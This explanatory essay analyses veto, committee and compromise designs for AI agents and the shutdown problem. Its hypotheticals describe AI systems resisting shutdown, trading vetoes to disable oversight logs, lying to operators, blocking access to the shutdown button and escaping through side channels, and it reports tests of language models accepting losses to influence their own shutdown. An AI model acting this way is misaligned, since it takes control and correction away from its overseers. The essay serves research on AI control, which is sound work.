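# Vetoes and compromise rules inside AI agents, and whether a partial constraint limits the harm a misaligned optimiser does

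## What a veto guarantees and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial agents pursue what their designers and users want. Several proposals divide an agent into parts and let one part block another, or bargain with it, so that a part with a bad goal cannot act alone. How safe this makes the agent depends on exactly what the blocking part protects, and explaining that requires a few ideas from decision theory.

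### Plans, goals and side effects

In the standard model of a rational agent, a utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and a set of beliefs gives each outcome a probability for each action the agent might take. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of where this model breaks down, treats most optimisation as a variant of the same rule, in which a procedure does real computational work to find a candidate that scores well. When the candidates are plans, optimisation is a search over plans.

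An agent is misaligned when the strong pursuit of its goal conflicts with what the designers or users want. This can happen without malice, because designers can rarely write down everything they care about. They instead give the agent a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want, and a strong search magnifies small differences between the proxy and what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a subagent (a part with a goal of its own) that cares only about making money. It might propose plans that seem only to make money but actually destroy the world to make more of it.

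The destruction in that story is a side effect, a change in the world that the goal neither rewards nor penalises. Side effects are not always accidents. If a delivery robot is scored only on speed, and the route through the flower bed is two seconds faster, the robot will go through the flower bed every time.

One response is to separate the part of an agent that makes plans from the part that approves them. Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes "open agencies" in which some models generate many plans, others criticise them and help select among them, and others carry out the chosen steps under a budget and a schedule. He expects this separation to make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail of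 this kind, a separate system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and raises a warning if it exceeds a set threshold. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a modest version in which a guardrail model reads the user's instruction, the screen and the next proposed action, then either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe.

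The *proposer* is the part of the agent that searches for plans and puts them forward. Its goal is misaligned in the cases that matter here. The *veto-holder* can block a plan but need not be able to propose one. The *default action* is what the agent does when the veto-holder blocks a plan.

### The veto inequality

Let V be the veto-holder's utility function, E the expectation according to its beliefs, and d the default action. Then any plan a that goes through satisfies

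E[V(a)] ≥ E[V(d)].

A veto guarantees its holder an outcome at least as good as the default, d, because the holder would block any plan that scored lower and the agent would do d instead. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, an online post about an agent with two subagents that each hold a veto, states that whatever the agent does must be at least as good as the default under both subagents' utility functions. A proposer gets the same protection without a formal veto, since it can decline to propose anything worse for itself than the default.

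This guarantee holds whatever the proposer's goal or intelligence. But V, E and d all describe the veto-holder's side of the arrangement, and the guarantee doesn't refer to what the designers want. Harm can arise through what each symbol describes, and also by a route that none of them describes.

If V leaves something out, a plan can destroy any amount of that thing without lowering E[V(a)]. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* acknowledges this problem in its own design, where neither subagent would particularly care if the agent's actions killed the human operators as a side effect.

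The expectation E rests on the veto-holder's beliefs, which may be wrong. Random errors in those beliefs matter more when the proposer searches for plans that pass than they would if it picked plans blindly. A plan that is bad by V passes only when the veto-holder overrates it, so the search tends to find overrated plans. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any set of beliefs can foresee the problems in proposals "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior", and they would not trust a human judge in that position either. They add that an agent with intelligent parts should not depend on outsmarting those parts unless there is a strong account of why it always can.

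The veto-holder accepts anything it prefers to the default d, so a terrible default can let through very bad outcomes. Doing nothing, the obvious default, is dangerous for a system halfway through an operation or driving a lorry. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), a paper in economic theory, assumes that the status quo has a fixed payoff, but notes that it may not be a safe option after a real rejection. If the default is instead the best outcome the veto-holder can get, the veto-holder blocks everything and the agent is useless. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* therefore requires that the subagent in favour of shutdown be able to get a better outcome than doing nothing would give it.

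A veto covers only the channel it controls. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent inside the world it acts on has no well-defined output channel, because its computations are physical events too. In one often imagined case, an AI transmits mobile-phone signals by modulating its own memory accesses, without ever submitting a plan. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* lists "break out" among its unsolved problems, and a commenter there points out that each subagent would have a motive to get rid of the other and its veto. A veto also requires that its holder control the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that once developers have published a model's weights for anyone to run, the worry is less that the agent erodes the human veto than that the veto "was never sovereign".

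*Non-Adversarial Principle*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, draws a harsher conclusion from gaps like these. It argues that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then count on something else to stop it. If they expect the AI to search and find nothing, safety depends on their having thought of every class of strategy the search might reach. A veto would then be a backup, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they design the plant not to melt down. This seems right as a ranking of priorities, but it is less helpful as a method because the entry also calls implementing its principle a major open problem. Until that problem is solved, it is worth knowing how much harm a veto can prevent.

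### Three plans

A small example shows the first gap. The default scores (0, 0), with the proposer's score first and the veto-holder's second, and the proposer finds three plans.

| Plan | Proposer's utility | Veto-holder's utility | Damage that V omits | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Plan 1 | 100 | −5 | – | Veto-holder would block it |
| Plan 2 | 80 | 0.1 | 50 | Proposer offers it and it passes |
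| Plan 3 | 20 | 5 | 0 | Proposer never offers it |

The proposer likes Plan 1 best but foresees the veto, so it offers Plan 2. The veto-holder approves because 0.1 is greater than 0. The inequality holds, but the world is 50 units worse off in a way that V does not measure. Plan 3 would have given the veto-holder fifty times as much and done no damage, but the veto-holder cannot propose it.

Suppose the veto-holder did count the damage, at some weight w. Plan 2 would then be worth 0.1 − 50w to it, which is negative when w exceeds 0.002. So even a veto-holder that gave the damage a small fraction of its true importance would block Plan 2, and the proposer would fall back on Plan 3. But the proposer is a search, and with more plans to choose from, it can look for one that is worth slightly more to the veto-holder. At w = 0.003, a plan that yields 0.2 instead of 0.1 gets the same 50 units of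 damage through. The proposer can also look for plans that cause a kind of damage V still omits.

### The proposer as agenda setter

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled the bargaining half of this example. In their model, only a local body, such as a school board, may propose a budget. Voters accept or reject the proposal by majority, and if they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. The body wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority likes at least as much as the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is for voters, the larger the budget the body can get them to accept.

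Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is good, voters approve only a modest new one or none at all. If it is bad enough, they approve one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one, because the department doesn't offer a cheaper one. Similarly, in the three-plan example, if the veto-holder's default drops from 0 to −5, Plan 1 also passes and the proposer gets 100.

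The result is easiest to see with a single veto-holder, which is how *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) restates it. Policies are points on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The veto-holder has an ideal point v between them and dislikes deviations in either direction equally, so it accepts anything from 0 to 2v. If v is 0.3, the proposer offers 0.6, which is as bad for the veto-holder as no change. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) describes this as the setter extracting all the surplus. The veto-holder gains only when v is above one half, because the proposer's ideal is then already acceptable and the proposer has no reason to go further. In the table, the veto-holder gets 0.1 of a possible 5, and only because the menu has nothing closer to zero.

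How far this carries over to AI agents depends partly on two assumptions in the 1978 model, that the setter knows the other side's preferences and that it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Kartik and colleagues show that a proposer unsure of the veto-holder's ideal may do best to offer the whole range from 0 to 1 and let the veto-holder pick, which largely removes the advantage of proposing. Repeated offers can help either side. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) finds equilibria in which a patient veto-holder wears the proposer down, and others in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit in advance. For legislatures that vote on one proposal after another, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*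 (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under a condition on preferences, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any initial default.

An AI proposer may fit the 1978 assumptions better than a school board does. It can learn from many trials what the veto-holder lets through, and in *OSGuard* the guardrail returns a short reason for each block before the agent tries again from the same state. One remedy is to take control of the agenda away from the proposer. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) moves the generation, filtering and presentation of options into components outside the agent. Another remedy is for the veto-holder to commit to refusing anything below, say, 5, which would force the proposer down to Plan 3. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* objects that every part with a veto can make the same threat and demand its share.

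However, more bargaining power would not close the gap in V. If Plan 3 had caused the 50 units of damage, a veto-holder with full control of the agenda would still have chosen that plan.

### Three senses of "partial"

Each of the vetoes so far is a partial constraint because it covers only some of what matters. "Partial" has three senses here, and a constraint can be complete in one sense but have many gaps in another.

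A partial constraint may cover only some outcomes, as V does when it leaves out the damage. It may also bind only some agents. Even a veto-holder whose utility perfectly matched the designers' values would achieve little if the proposer could build a second agent that submits its plans to no one. Or the constraint may limit how hard the proposer searches, without specifying which outcomes are bad.

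Limits on the amount of optimisation work differently from a veto. If the proposer in the same table puts forward one of its three plans at random instead of its favourite, it proposes Plan 2 one time in three, and the expected damage falls from 50 to about 17. If Plan 2 were the only harmful plan among a thousand, the expected damage would be 0.05. This reduction doesn't require anyone to measure the damage, but it depends on harmful plans being rare among those the agent draws from, and choosing at random also makes the agent worse at everything useful. An unrestricted search gets no safer as harmless plans are added, provided that Plan 2 remains the best for the proposer among the plans the veto-holder will pass.

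Each of the following cases changes one part of this arrangement. Committees in which every subagent must agree give each subagent a veto, and the shutdown design gives its two subagents opposite beliefs as well as different goals. Compromise rules drop the veto and weigh an aligned goal against a misaligned one, which could leave the aligned side better off than under the default. A theorem about omitted attributes concerns how bad the gap in V can get, and a further argument concerns whether a misaligned proposer would find that gap when the rest of the agent is aligned. Constraints on an agent that can build other agents test the second sense of "partial". Giving every plausible model of the world a veto is an attempt to repair E. The amount of optimisation comes last, because any bound on harm must specify how much free search it allows.

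## Committees in which every subagent must agree

A single veto-holder protects only what its own utility function counts. An extension is to give every subagent a veto, so that the agent makes a change only when all of them accept it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came to such committees by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. His post *Why Subagents?* argued that a market of utility-maximising traders offers nobody a free profit but has no utility function of its own. He concluded that a committee of maximisers could represent any system with these two properties. Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) recounted that argument and retracted part of it, for a reason that matters to anyone building a veto into an agent.

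### An agent that keeps the topping it has

Wentworth's example is an agent that chooses pizzas. It likes any topping better than plain cheese, and it likes pepperoni and mushroom together better than either alone. It has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, so it keeps whichever it already has.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The pizza agent's preferences are incomplete because it has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Suppose the agent has pepperoni and someone offers it mushroom plus a penny. An indifferent agent would accept, since it likes the toppings equally and gains a penny. The pizza agent refuses, and if it had mushroom it would also refuse pepperoni plus a penny. No utility function fits both refusals, because pepperoni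 would have to be worth at least as much as mushroom plus a penny, and mushroom at least as much as pepperoni plus a penny.

A money pump, the classic way to cheat an agent with inconsistent preferences, is a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together return it to where it started with less money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade around the circle, as long as someone keeps offering them. The pizza agent cannot be cheated this way because its preferences contain no circle. Each trade it accepts takes it to something it prefers, so no series of accepted trades can return it to the same pizza with less money.

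A committee of two reproduces this behaviour exactly. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, so their pair of utilities is (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. The committee accepts a swap if it makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. It will go from cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but one member will always veto a swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

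The same construction works for any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. Each option gets a list of numbers, one per member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. The size of the smallest committee that can represent the preferences is called their order dimension. Complete preferences without ties have dimension one, so the committee is a single ordinary maximiser. The pizza agent needs two members, and an agent that treated three toppings the same way would need three. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

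Here the default action d in the veto inequality is to keep what the agent has, and the inequality protects every member at once. Each accepted trade becomes the new default, so no member's utility can fall as long as the world doesn't change while the committee disagrees. If the agent has only cheese and must choose between pepperoni and mushroom, the vetoes do not determine which it takes. Vetoes also do not block damage that no member's utility counts, however many members the committee has.

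### How members gain by giving up vetoes

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two of them are the committee. They share one pizza. Strangers offer to swap it for other pizzas, and either Wentworth or Lorell can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows.

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

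John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore stay on mushroom even though accepting two successive offers would have got them pepperoni.

John and David can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees not to veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

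Suppose that half the time David and John have mushroom and receive one offer of anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and receive one offer of pepperoni. Without the contract they veto both swaps, so David expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and John expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. With it, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which gives David 2.5 and John 2. Both gain because the contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

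This contract can fail when one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. David would then give up anchovy too often, so he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether a promise takes effect. Here David should waive his veto with probability one third.

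| Arrangement | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always waive | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always waives, David with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The general argument starts with three options A, B and C, where the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with such a triple strongly incomplete. The system can add a preference for C over A with some probability, and a preference for B over C with some other probability. Raising the first probability makes the system end up with C more often, and raising the second makes it end up with C less often. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves the frequency of C unchanged. The net result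 is that B replaces A some of the time, which every member prefers.

As long as such a triple remains, the members can gain from another contract. When none remains, the options fall into ranked groups with no preferences inside a group. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function, so the committee has become a single maximiser. The original pizza agent has no such triple among its four pizzas, but it acquires one when the menu adds mushroom plus a penny, which it prefers to mushroom but cannot compare with pepperoni.

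### A veto with a price

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that their result, if it holds, is bad news for alignment schemes that rely on an agent's preferences staying incomplete. It would also weaken vetoes, because a subagent that can trade its veto may allow an action it would otherwise block if it gets enough in return.

Suppose a veto-holder is meant to stop an agent from switching off the logs that people use to check its work. Switching them off would raise the proposer's utility by 10 and lower the veto-holder's by 5. More frequent inspections would raise the veto-holder's utility by 6 and lower the proposer's by 3, and the proposer can block them. If the two vote on each matter separately, the logs stay on and inspections don't increase. If they can trade, the proposer accepts the inspections, the veto-holder lets the logs be switched off, and they gain 7 and 1 respectively. This outcome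 is acceptable if the veto-holder's utility function weighs logs against inspections as the designers would. If the designers wanted the logs on whatever else happened, the veto doesn't guarantee it, because the proposer can win the veto-holder's consent by offering enough in return, and a capable proposer may be able to offer a lot.

After the trade, the veto inequality holds only on average. Each member expects to gain when it signs, but it can lose on a particular occasion, as David does whenever his waiver takes effect and he gets pepperoni instead of anchovy. That is a reasonable deal over many pizzas. But when the veto is meant to prevent irreversible harm, a single occasion on which the holder has traded away its vote may be enough for that harm to happen.

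Giving the veto-holder only one concern does not entirely solve this. A subagent that cares only about the total hours of logging would let the proposer switch off the logs today in return for more hours next month. To rule out such trades, the subagent would have to treat even a single breach as something no gain could make up for. It would then block almost every plan, since nearly all plans carry some small chance of a breach.

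The contract depends on several conditions. It has to be binding, because John would prefer to veto the anchovy once it arrives. The members also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two members with different beliefs may find no probabilities that suit them both, although different beliefs also create opportunities to bet, and the shutdown design relies on such a bet. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader doubts that members can always reach a deal, since contracts may take a lot of resources to make and rational traders with private information sometimes fail to make trades that would benefit both. Another points out that some exchanges are irreversible, as when a member gives up its life as its half of a bargain and so can't be around for the other half.

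Designers could try to exploit these conditions by building members that cannot make promises and that consider only the trade in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the standard procedure for training neural networks) might do the contracting for the members, by adjusting their preferences in advance to get better results. The training process would then fill the gaps even though no member ever negotiated.

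### Keeping the gaps without losing out

Elliott Thornley, now at MIT, wants agents to have preference gaps because of a result he proved about shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it. Under six assumptions, including that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end, the agent acts on its overall preferences about what follows from a shutdown. If it thinks it can do more good by staying on, it will prevent the button from being pressed, and if it thinks shutting down would do more good, it will cause the shutdown. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption of completeness. An agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no reason to give anything up to get either.

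In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he replies that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent that follows it refuses any trade that ranks below its present option on at least one of its utility functions, without considering what the trade might lead to. He proposes another rule, the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another available one ends at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

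Suppose an agent with David's and John's utility functions has mushroom and knows that it can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. The utilities for David and John, in that order, are (1, 2) for mushroom, (3, 1) for anchovy and (2, 3) for pepperoni. Pepperoni beats mushroom on both scores, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. It permits either anchovy or pepperoni, since neither beats the other on both. The agent needs no contract to avoid the loss that Wentworth and Lorell identified, and the gap between anchovy and pepperoni remains.

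But John has lost his veto. The agent started with a pizza worth 2 to him and may finish with anchovy, worth 1. The Caprice Rule prevents results that are worse for one member and no better for the other, but it still allows John to end up below the default. So this defence of incomplete preferences doesn't preserve the committee's value as a safety device, because it keeps the gaps in the agent's preferences by dropping the rule that each member can block a loss.

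Thornley also argued that an agent need not close the gaps in its preferences. The Caprice Rule keeps it from losing out if it foresees the later trade, and if it doesn't, it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will receive, and that following the rule may complete its preferences slowly, one decision at a time. Thornley answered the first point by treating an uncertain later offer as a lottery that the agent can compare with its other options. He granted that the agent's preferences may become more complete as it makes choices, though this might take a very long time or never finish. He also acknowledged that his agent might be indifferent to completing them at once, and that he had not found a way around this.

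Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this line of reply into theorems. Petersen distinguishes two problems. An exploitable agent has preferences that force it into a sure loss, while an agent that fails to be "opportunistic" may accept a sure loss, or miss a sure gain, because its preferences allow it to. The pizza agent had only the second problem, which is how it could stay on mushroom. Petersen amends a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under the amended rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent can choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule while reasoning backwards from the end avoids both problems, even under uncertainty.

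Such an agent might still gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. The formal results cover an agent that discovers new branches of its decision problem as it goes. If the branches contain no new outcomes, its choices stay as open as they were. If they do, some gaps in its preferences may close, but only up to a limit. Suppose every outcome has a type and a quality, and the agent can compare only outcomes of the same type. It will learn to reject all but the best outcome of each type, but its choice among those best outcomes will stay arbitrary however many decisions it faces. For an agent that knows all the branches from the start, Petersen acknowledges that the argument is conceptual.

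In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects to that argument. As he reads the rule, the agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In a shutdown problem, it might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button and then actively stop people from pressing it. Petersen's own illustration is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. This is harmless for a mule, but with an AI it matters whether it lets someone turn it around halfway. I find Wentworth more convincing on that question, though Petersen's proofs do refute the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences must forgo sure gains.

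To answer this, Thornley's full proposal adds a strict preference, Timestep Dominance, to the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent must prefer option A to option B if A does at least as well as B for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Resisting shutdown usually uses time or energy that could have gone toward the agent's goal, so the agent should prefer not to resist, and closing a gap elsewhere would not reverse that strict preference. The weak point is the assumption that resisting takes resources away from the goal. An agent with idle computing power, or one that finds lying to its operators easier than collecting real data, might give up nothing by resisting.

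The two sides therefore assume different kinds of agent. The members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee vote on one trade at a time but can make binding contracts beforehand. Thornley's and Petersen's agents need no contract, but they must compare whole plans and remember which options they have turned down. An AI's designers might choose the rule it starts with, but that rule would also have to survive training and any changes the AI makes to itself.

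### Training agents to have gaps

Researchers have begun to train preference gaps into real agents. Each agent is a single trained system with no veto-holding part, and the experiments test whether it can learn to lack a preference about when it shuts down. The experiments take random choice as the sign of a gap, whereas Wentworth's pizza agent shows a gap by keeping what it has.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to move around gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. A trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down, and its length is how long that takes. The aim is for the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. These preferences should make it pursue its goal well however long it runs, which they call usefulness. They expect the lack of preferences between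 different lengths to keep it from spending resources on changing when it shuts down, which they call neutrality.

The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing paths of the same length. The agent plays a series of short episodes and cannot tell them apart, so it cannot alternate between lengths. A simplified example has two episodes and two lengths. The best path of either length earns 1, and repeating a length cuts the second reward to 0.9. An agent that always picks the same length earns 1.9. One that picks either length with equal probability repeats itself half the time and earns 1.95 on average, which is the most it can get. Taking a poor path at either length only loses reward, so the best policy is to choose the length at random and then pursue the goal as well as possible. The gridworld agents learned to be useful and neutral.

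*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep-learning agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deep-learning agents scored 11 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward under one training algorithm, and 18 per cent higher under another. The language models' scores came close to the maximum.

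The most relevant test put the language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59 per cent to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. These shares look much better than the average probabilities because they count only the model's top choice. If Qwen samples its actions from its own probabilities, it will still accept a loss to influence its shutdown about three times in ten.

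## Two subagents with opposite beliefs about a shutdown button

Thornley's agents are meant to leave the shutdown button alone because they have no preference about when they stop. Wentworth and Lorell tried to get a similar result from subagents with ordinary, complete preferences. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which they posted in January 2024, gives a veto to each of two subagents, one that plans as if nobody will press the button and one that plans as if somebody will.

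*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Wentworth and Lorell also want the same behaviour from any agent that this agent builds, and from any agent that one builds in turn. They believe this combination gave the most trouble to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published a paper on the problem in 2015. They aim to get past the obstacles MIRI met, in a toy version of the problem.

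### The design

The toy version has two time steps. The agent acts, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again after seeing whether it was pressed. A single action can be large, such as building another agent. The *work subagent* has a utility function u1, which describes what the agent should do while it runs. The *shutdown subagent* has a utility function u2, which rewards shutting down. If the subagents can't agree on an action, the agent takes the default action.

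The two subagents maximise different expectations:

- Work subagent: E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- Shutdown subagent: E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations]

The do-operator comes from the theory of causal models, where it distinguishes making something happen from learning that it happened. Hearing a fire alarm should make you think a fire is more likely, unless you set the alarm off yourself. To calculate with do(alarm = ringing), you remove the alarm's dependence on its usual causes, set it to ringing, and leave your beliefs about those causes unchanged.

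A subagent that used ordinary conditional probabilities instead of do(button = unpressed) would have a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the work subagent runs a factory that fails half the time, and it wires the button so that a failure presses it. The factory has then succeeded in every case where the button stays unpressed. A subagent that considered only those cases would think the wiring had raised the chance of success from one half to one, although the factory fails as often as before. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* recalls that MIRI had met this problem in an agent that assigned zero probability to a press. Under do(button = unpressed), nothing in the model can cause a press, so the subagent has no reason to install the wiring.

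Opposite assumptions also prevent a trade that ordinary vetoes allow. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse any overall shift in probability between two classes of outcome and still manipulate the button to move probability within a class. Suppose that busy and quiet days are equally common and that the operators press the button on half of the days of each kind. Running is worth most on busy days, and shutting down is worth most on quiet ones. Two subagents with the same beliefs could agree to prevent presses on busy days and cause them on quiet ones. Both would gain and the overall chance of a press would still be one half, but the operators would no longer control the button. Under the do-operator, neither subagent thinks it can affect the press, so neither has a reason to make this trade.

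### Betting on the button

Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about this agent. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The work subagent agrees to follow u2 if someone presses it, and the shutdown subagent agrees to follow u1 if nobody does. Each plans as if it is certain to win, so neither expects to lose anything by betting. The bet is a binding contract, like the ones that complete a committee's preferences, but under this one the agent's preferences in the second step depend on the button. It pursues u1 if the button is unpressed and u2 if it is pressed.

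The second claim is that the agent keeps its options open in the first step, because the veto inequality protects both subagents. The table gives invented scores for four possible first actions.

| First action | u1 if unpressed | u2 if pressed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: do nothing | 0 | 0 | |
| Build a successor that nobody can stop | 10 | −10 | Shutdown subagent vetoes it |
| Build a successor that stops on command | 9 | 1 | Passes |
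| Build a successor that stops on command but injures the operators | 12 | 1 | Passes, and the agent prefers it |

The veto blocks the unstoppable successor, as Wentworth and Lorell want. The work subagent would have gained one more point from it than from the harmless stoppable one, but the shutdown subagent would have lost 10. A successor that pursued only u1 could still pass if it somehow did no worse than the default under u2.

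The last row shows the side-effect problem that Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in their design. The shutdown subagent gets 1 from either stoppable successor, so it has no reason to insist on the harmless one, and the work subagent gains 3 from the harmful one. The injury may also leave nobody able to press the button. The shutdown subagent still gives this successor a 1, because it plans as if the button will be pressed whatever the operators' condition.

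### Whether the agent leaves the button alone

The third claim is that the agent won't try to manipulate the button, since neither subagent believes its actions can affect the button. Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of this claim, because they worry that bets with outside agents, which model the button in the ordinary way, might bring back a motive to manipulate it.

One commenter tried to refute the claim with an example in which someone has entered the AI in a lottery. If the AI wins, it gets a lot of paperclips, which u1 rewards, and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter assumed three equally likely situations. In the first, the operators press the button, and in the second, they don't. Both utilities are 0 in these two situations. In the third, the AI gets control of the button, u1 is 6 and u2 is −6. The AI's only choice is whether to press the button in the third situation.

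With ordinary conditional probabilities, both subagents would want the button left unpressed. The work subagent would average over the unpressed cases and get 3, whereas it would get 0 if the AI pressed the button. The shutdown subagent would average over the pressed cases and get 0 instead of −3. They would therefore agree to a plan that controls the button. Under the do-operator, each subagent averages over all three situations with the button set from outside. If the scores depend only on the lottery, u1 averages 2 and u2 averages −2 whatever the AI plans to do with the button, so neither subagent gains from the plan. The commenter conceded that the example had assumed ordinary conditioning.

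The same commenter also worried that the subagents would keep people away from the button, and the do-operator doesn't remove this worry. The subagents have bet everything on the button, so they care a great deal about reading it correctly, but they have no reason to let people reach it. People could cut the wires or block the camera's view of it, and both subagents would want to prevent that. The commenter imagines the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans nearby.

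A reply elsewhere in the thread supports half of this picture. Another commenter had feared that the agent would copy itself without the part that carries the button's signal, since each subagent expects the signal to go its way. The reply is that both subagents want an accurate reading, because each expects the true state to favour it. That would protect the link from the button to the agent, but not the link from the operators to the button. The thread also confirms that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button. The hope is that the work subagent won't bother to remove it, since it doesn't expect anyone to press it. That safeguard is weak if the button is where the work subagent wants to put something else.

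### What the vetoes cost

The shutdown subagent needs something better than doing nothing, so one commenter suggests adding an action that does nothing except give it one extra point. This satisfies the assumption that the default isn't its best outcome, but doesn't by itself get any work done. A plan worth 9 to the work subagent and −0.5 to the shutdown subagent would still be worse for the shutdown subagent than the default. The two could agree to take the bonus action a third of the time and carry out the plan otherwise, which would give the shutdown subagent an average of exactly 0. Attaching the bonus to the plan itself would get the work done every time, but would also let through any other plan that carried the bonus and otherwise lowered the shutdown subagent's score by less than a point. Another commenter thinks choosing a default is almost certainly as hard as the problem the design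 is meant to solve.

Investments raise a similar difficulty. In one commenter's example, the default yields 0 at every step if no shutdown occurs, while the action "Invest" yields −1 at first and 10 at every later step. People would usually want the agent to invest, but a subagent that is certain of shutdown at the second step expects only the −1 and vetoes. The reply is that u1 and u2 are separate functions, so a loss under u1 need not be a loss under u2. This answers the example, but u2 must then leave ordinary spending unpenalised while still penalising spending that makes a later shutdown harder.

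Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the work subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues u1. Threats to veto everything could prevent this. The commenter who raised that objection considers two remedies. One is to tie bargaining power to computing power, which would make the subagents' behaviour harder to predict. The other is to make the subagents believe that threats won't benefit them, which might distort their other decisions. Another idea is to make some vetoes work only part of the time. If the shutdown subagent's veto worked nine times in ten and the proposer could try repeatedly, a proposal to create an unstoppable successor would have a better than even chance of passing within seven independent attempts.

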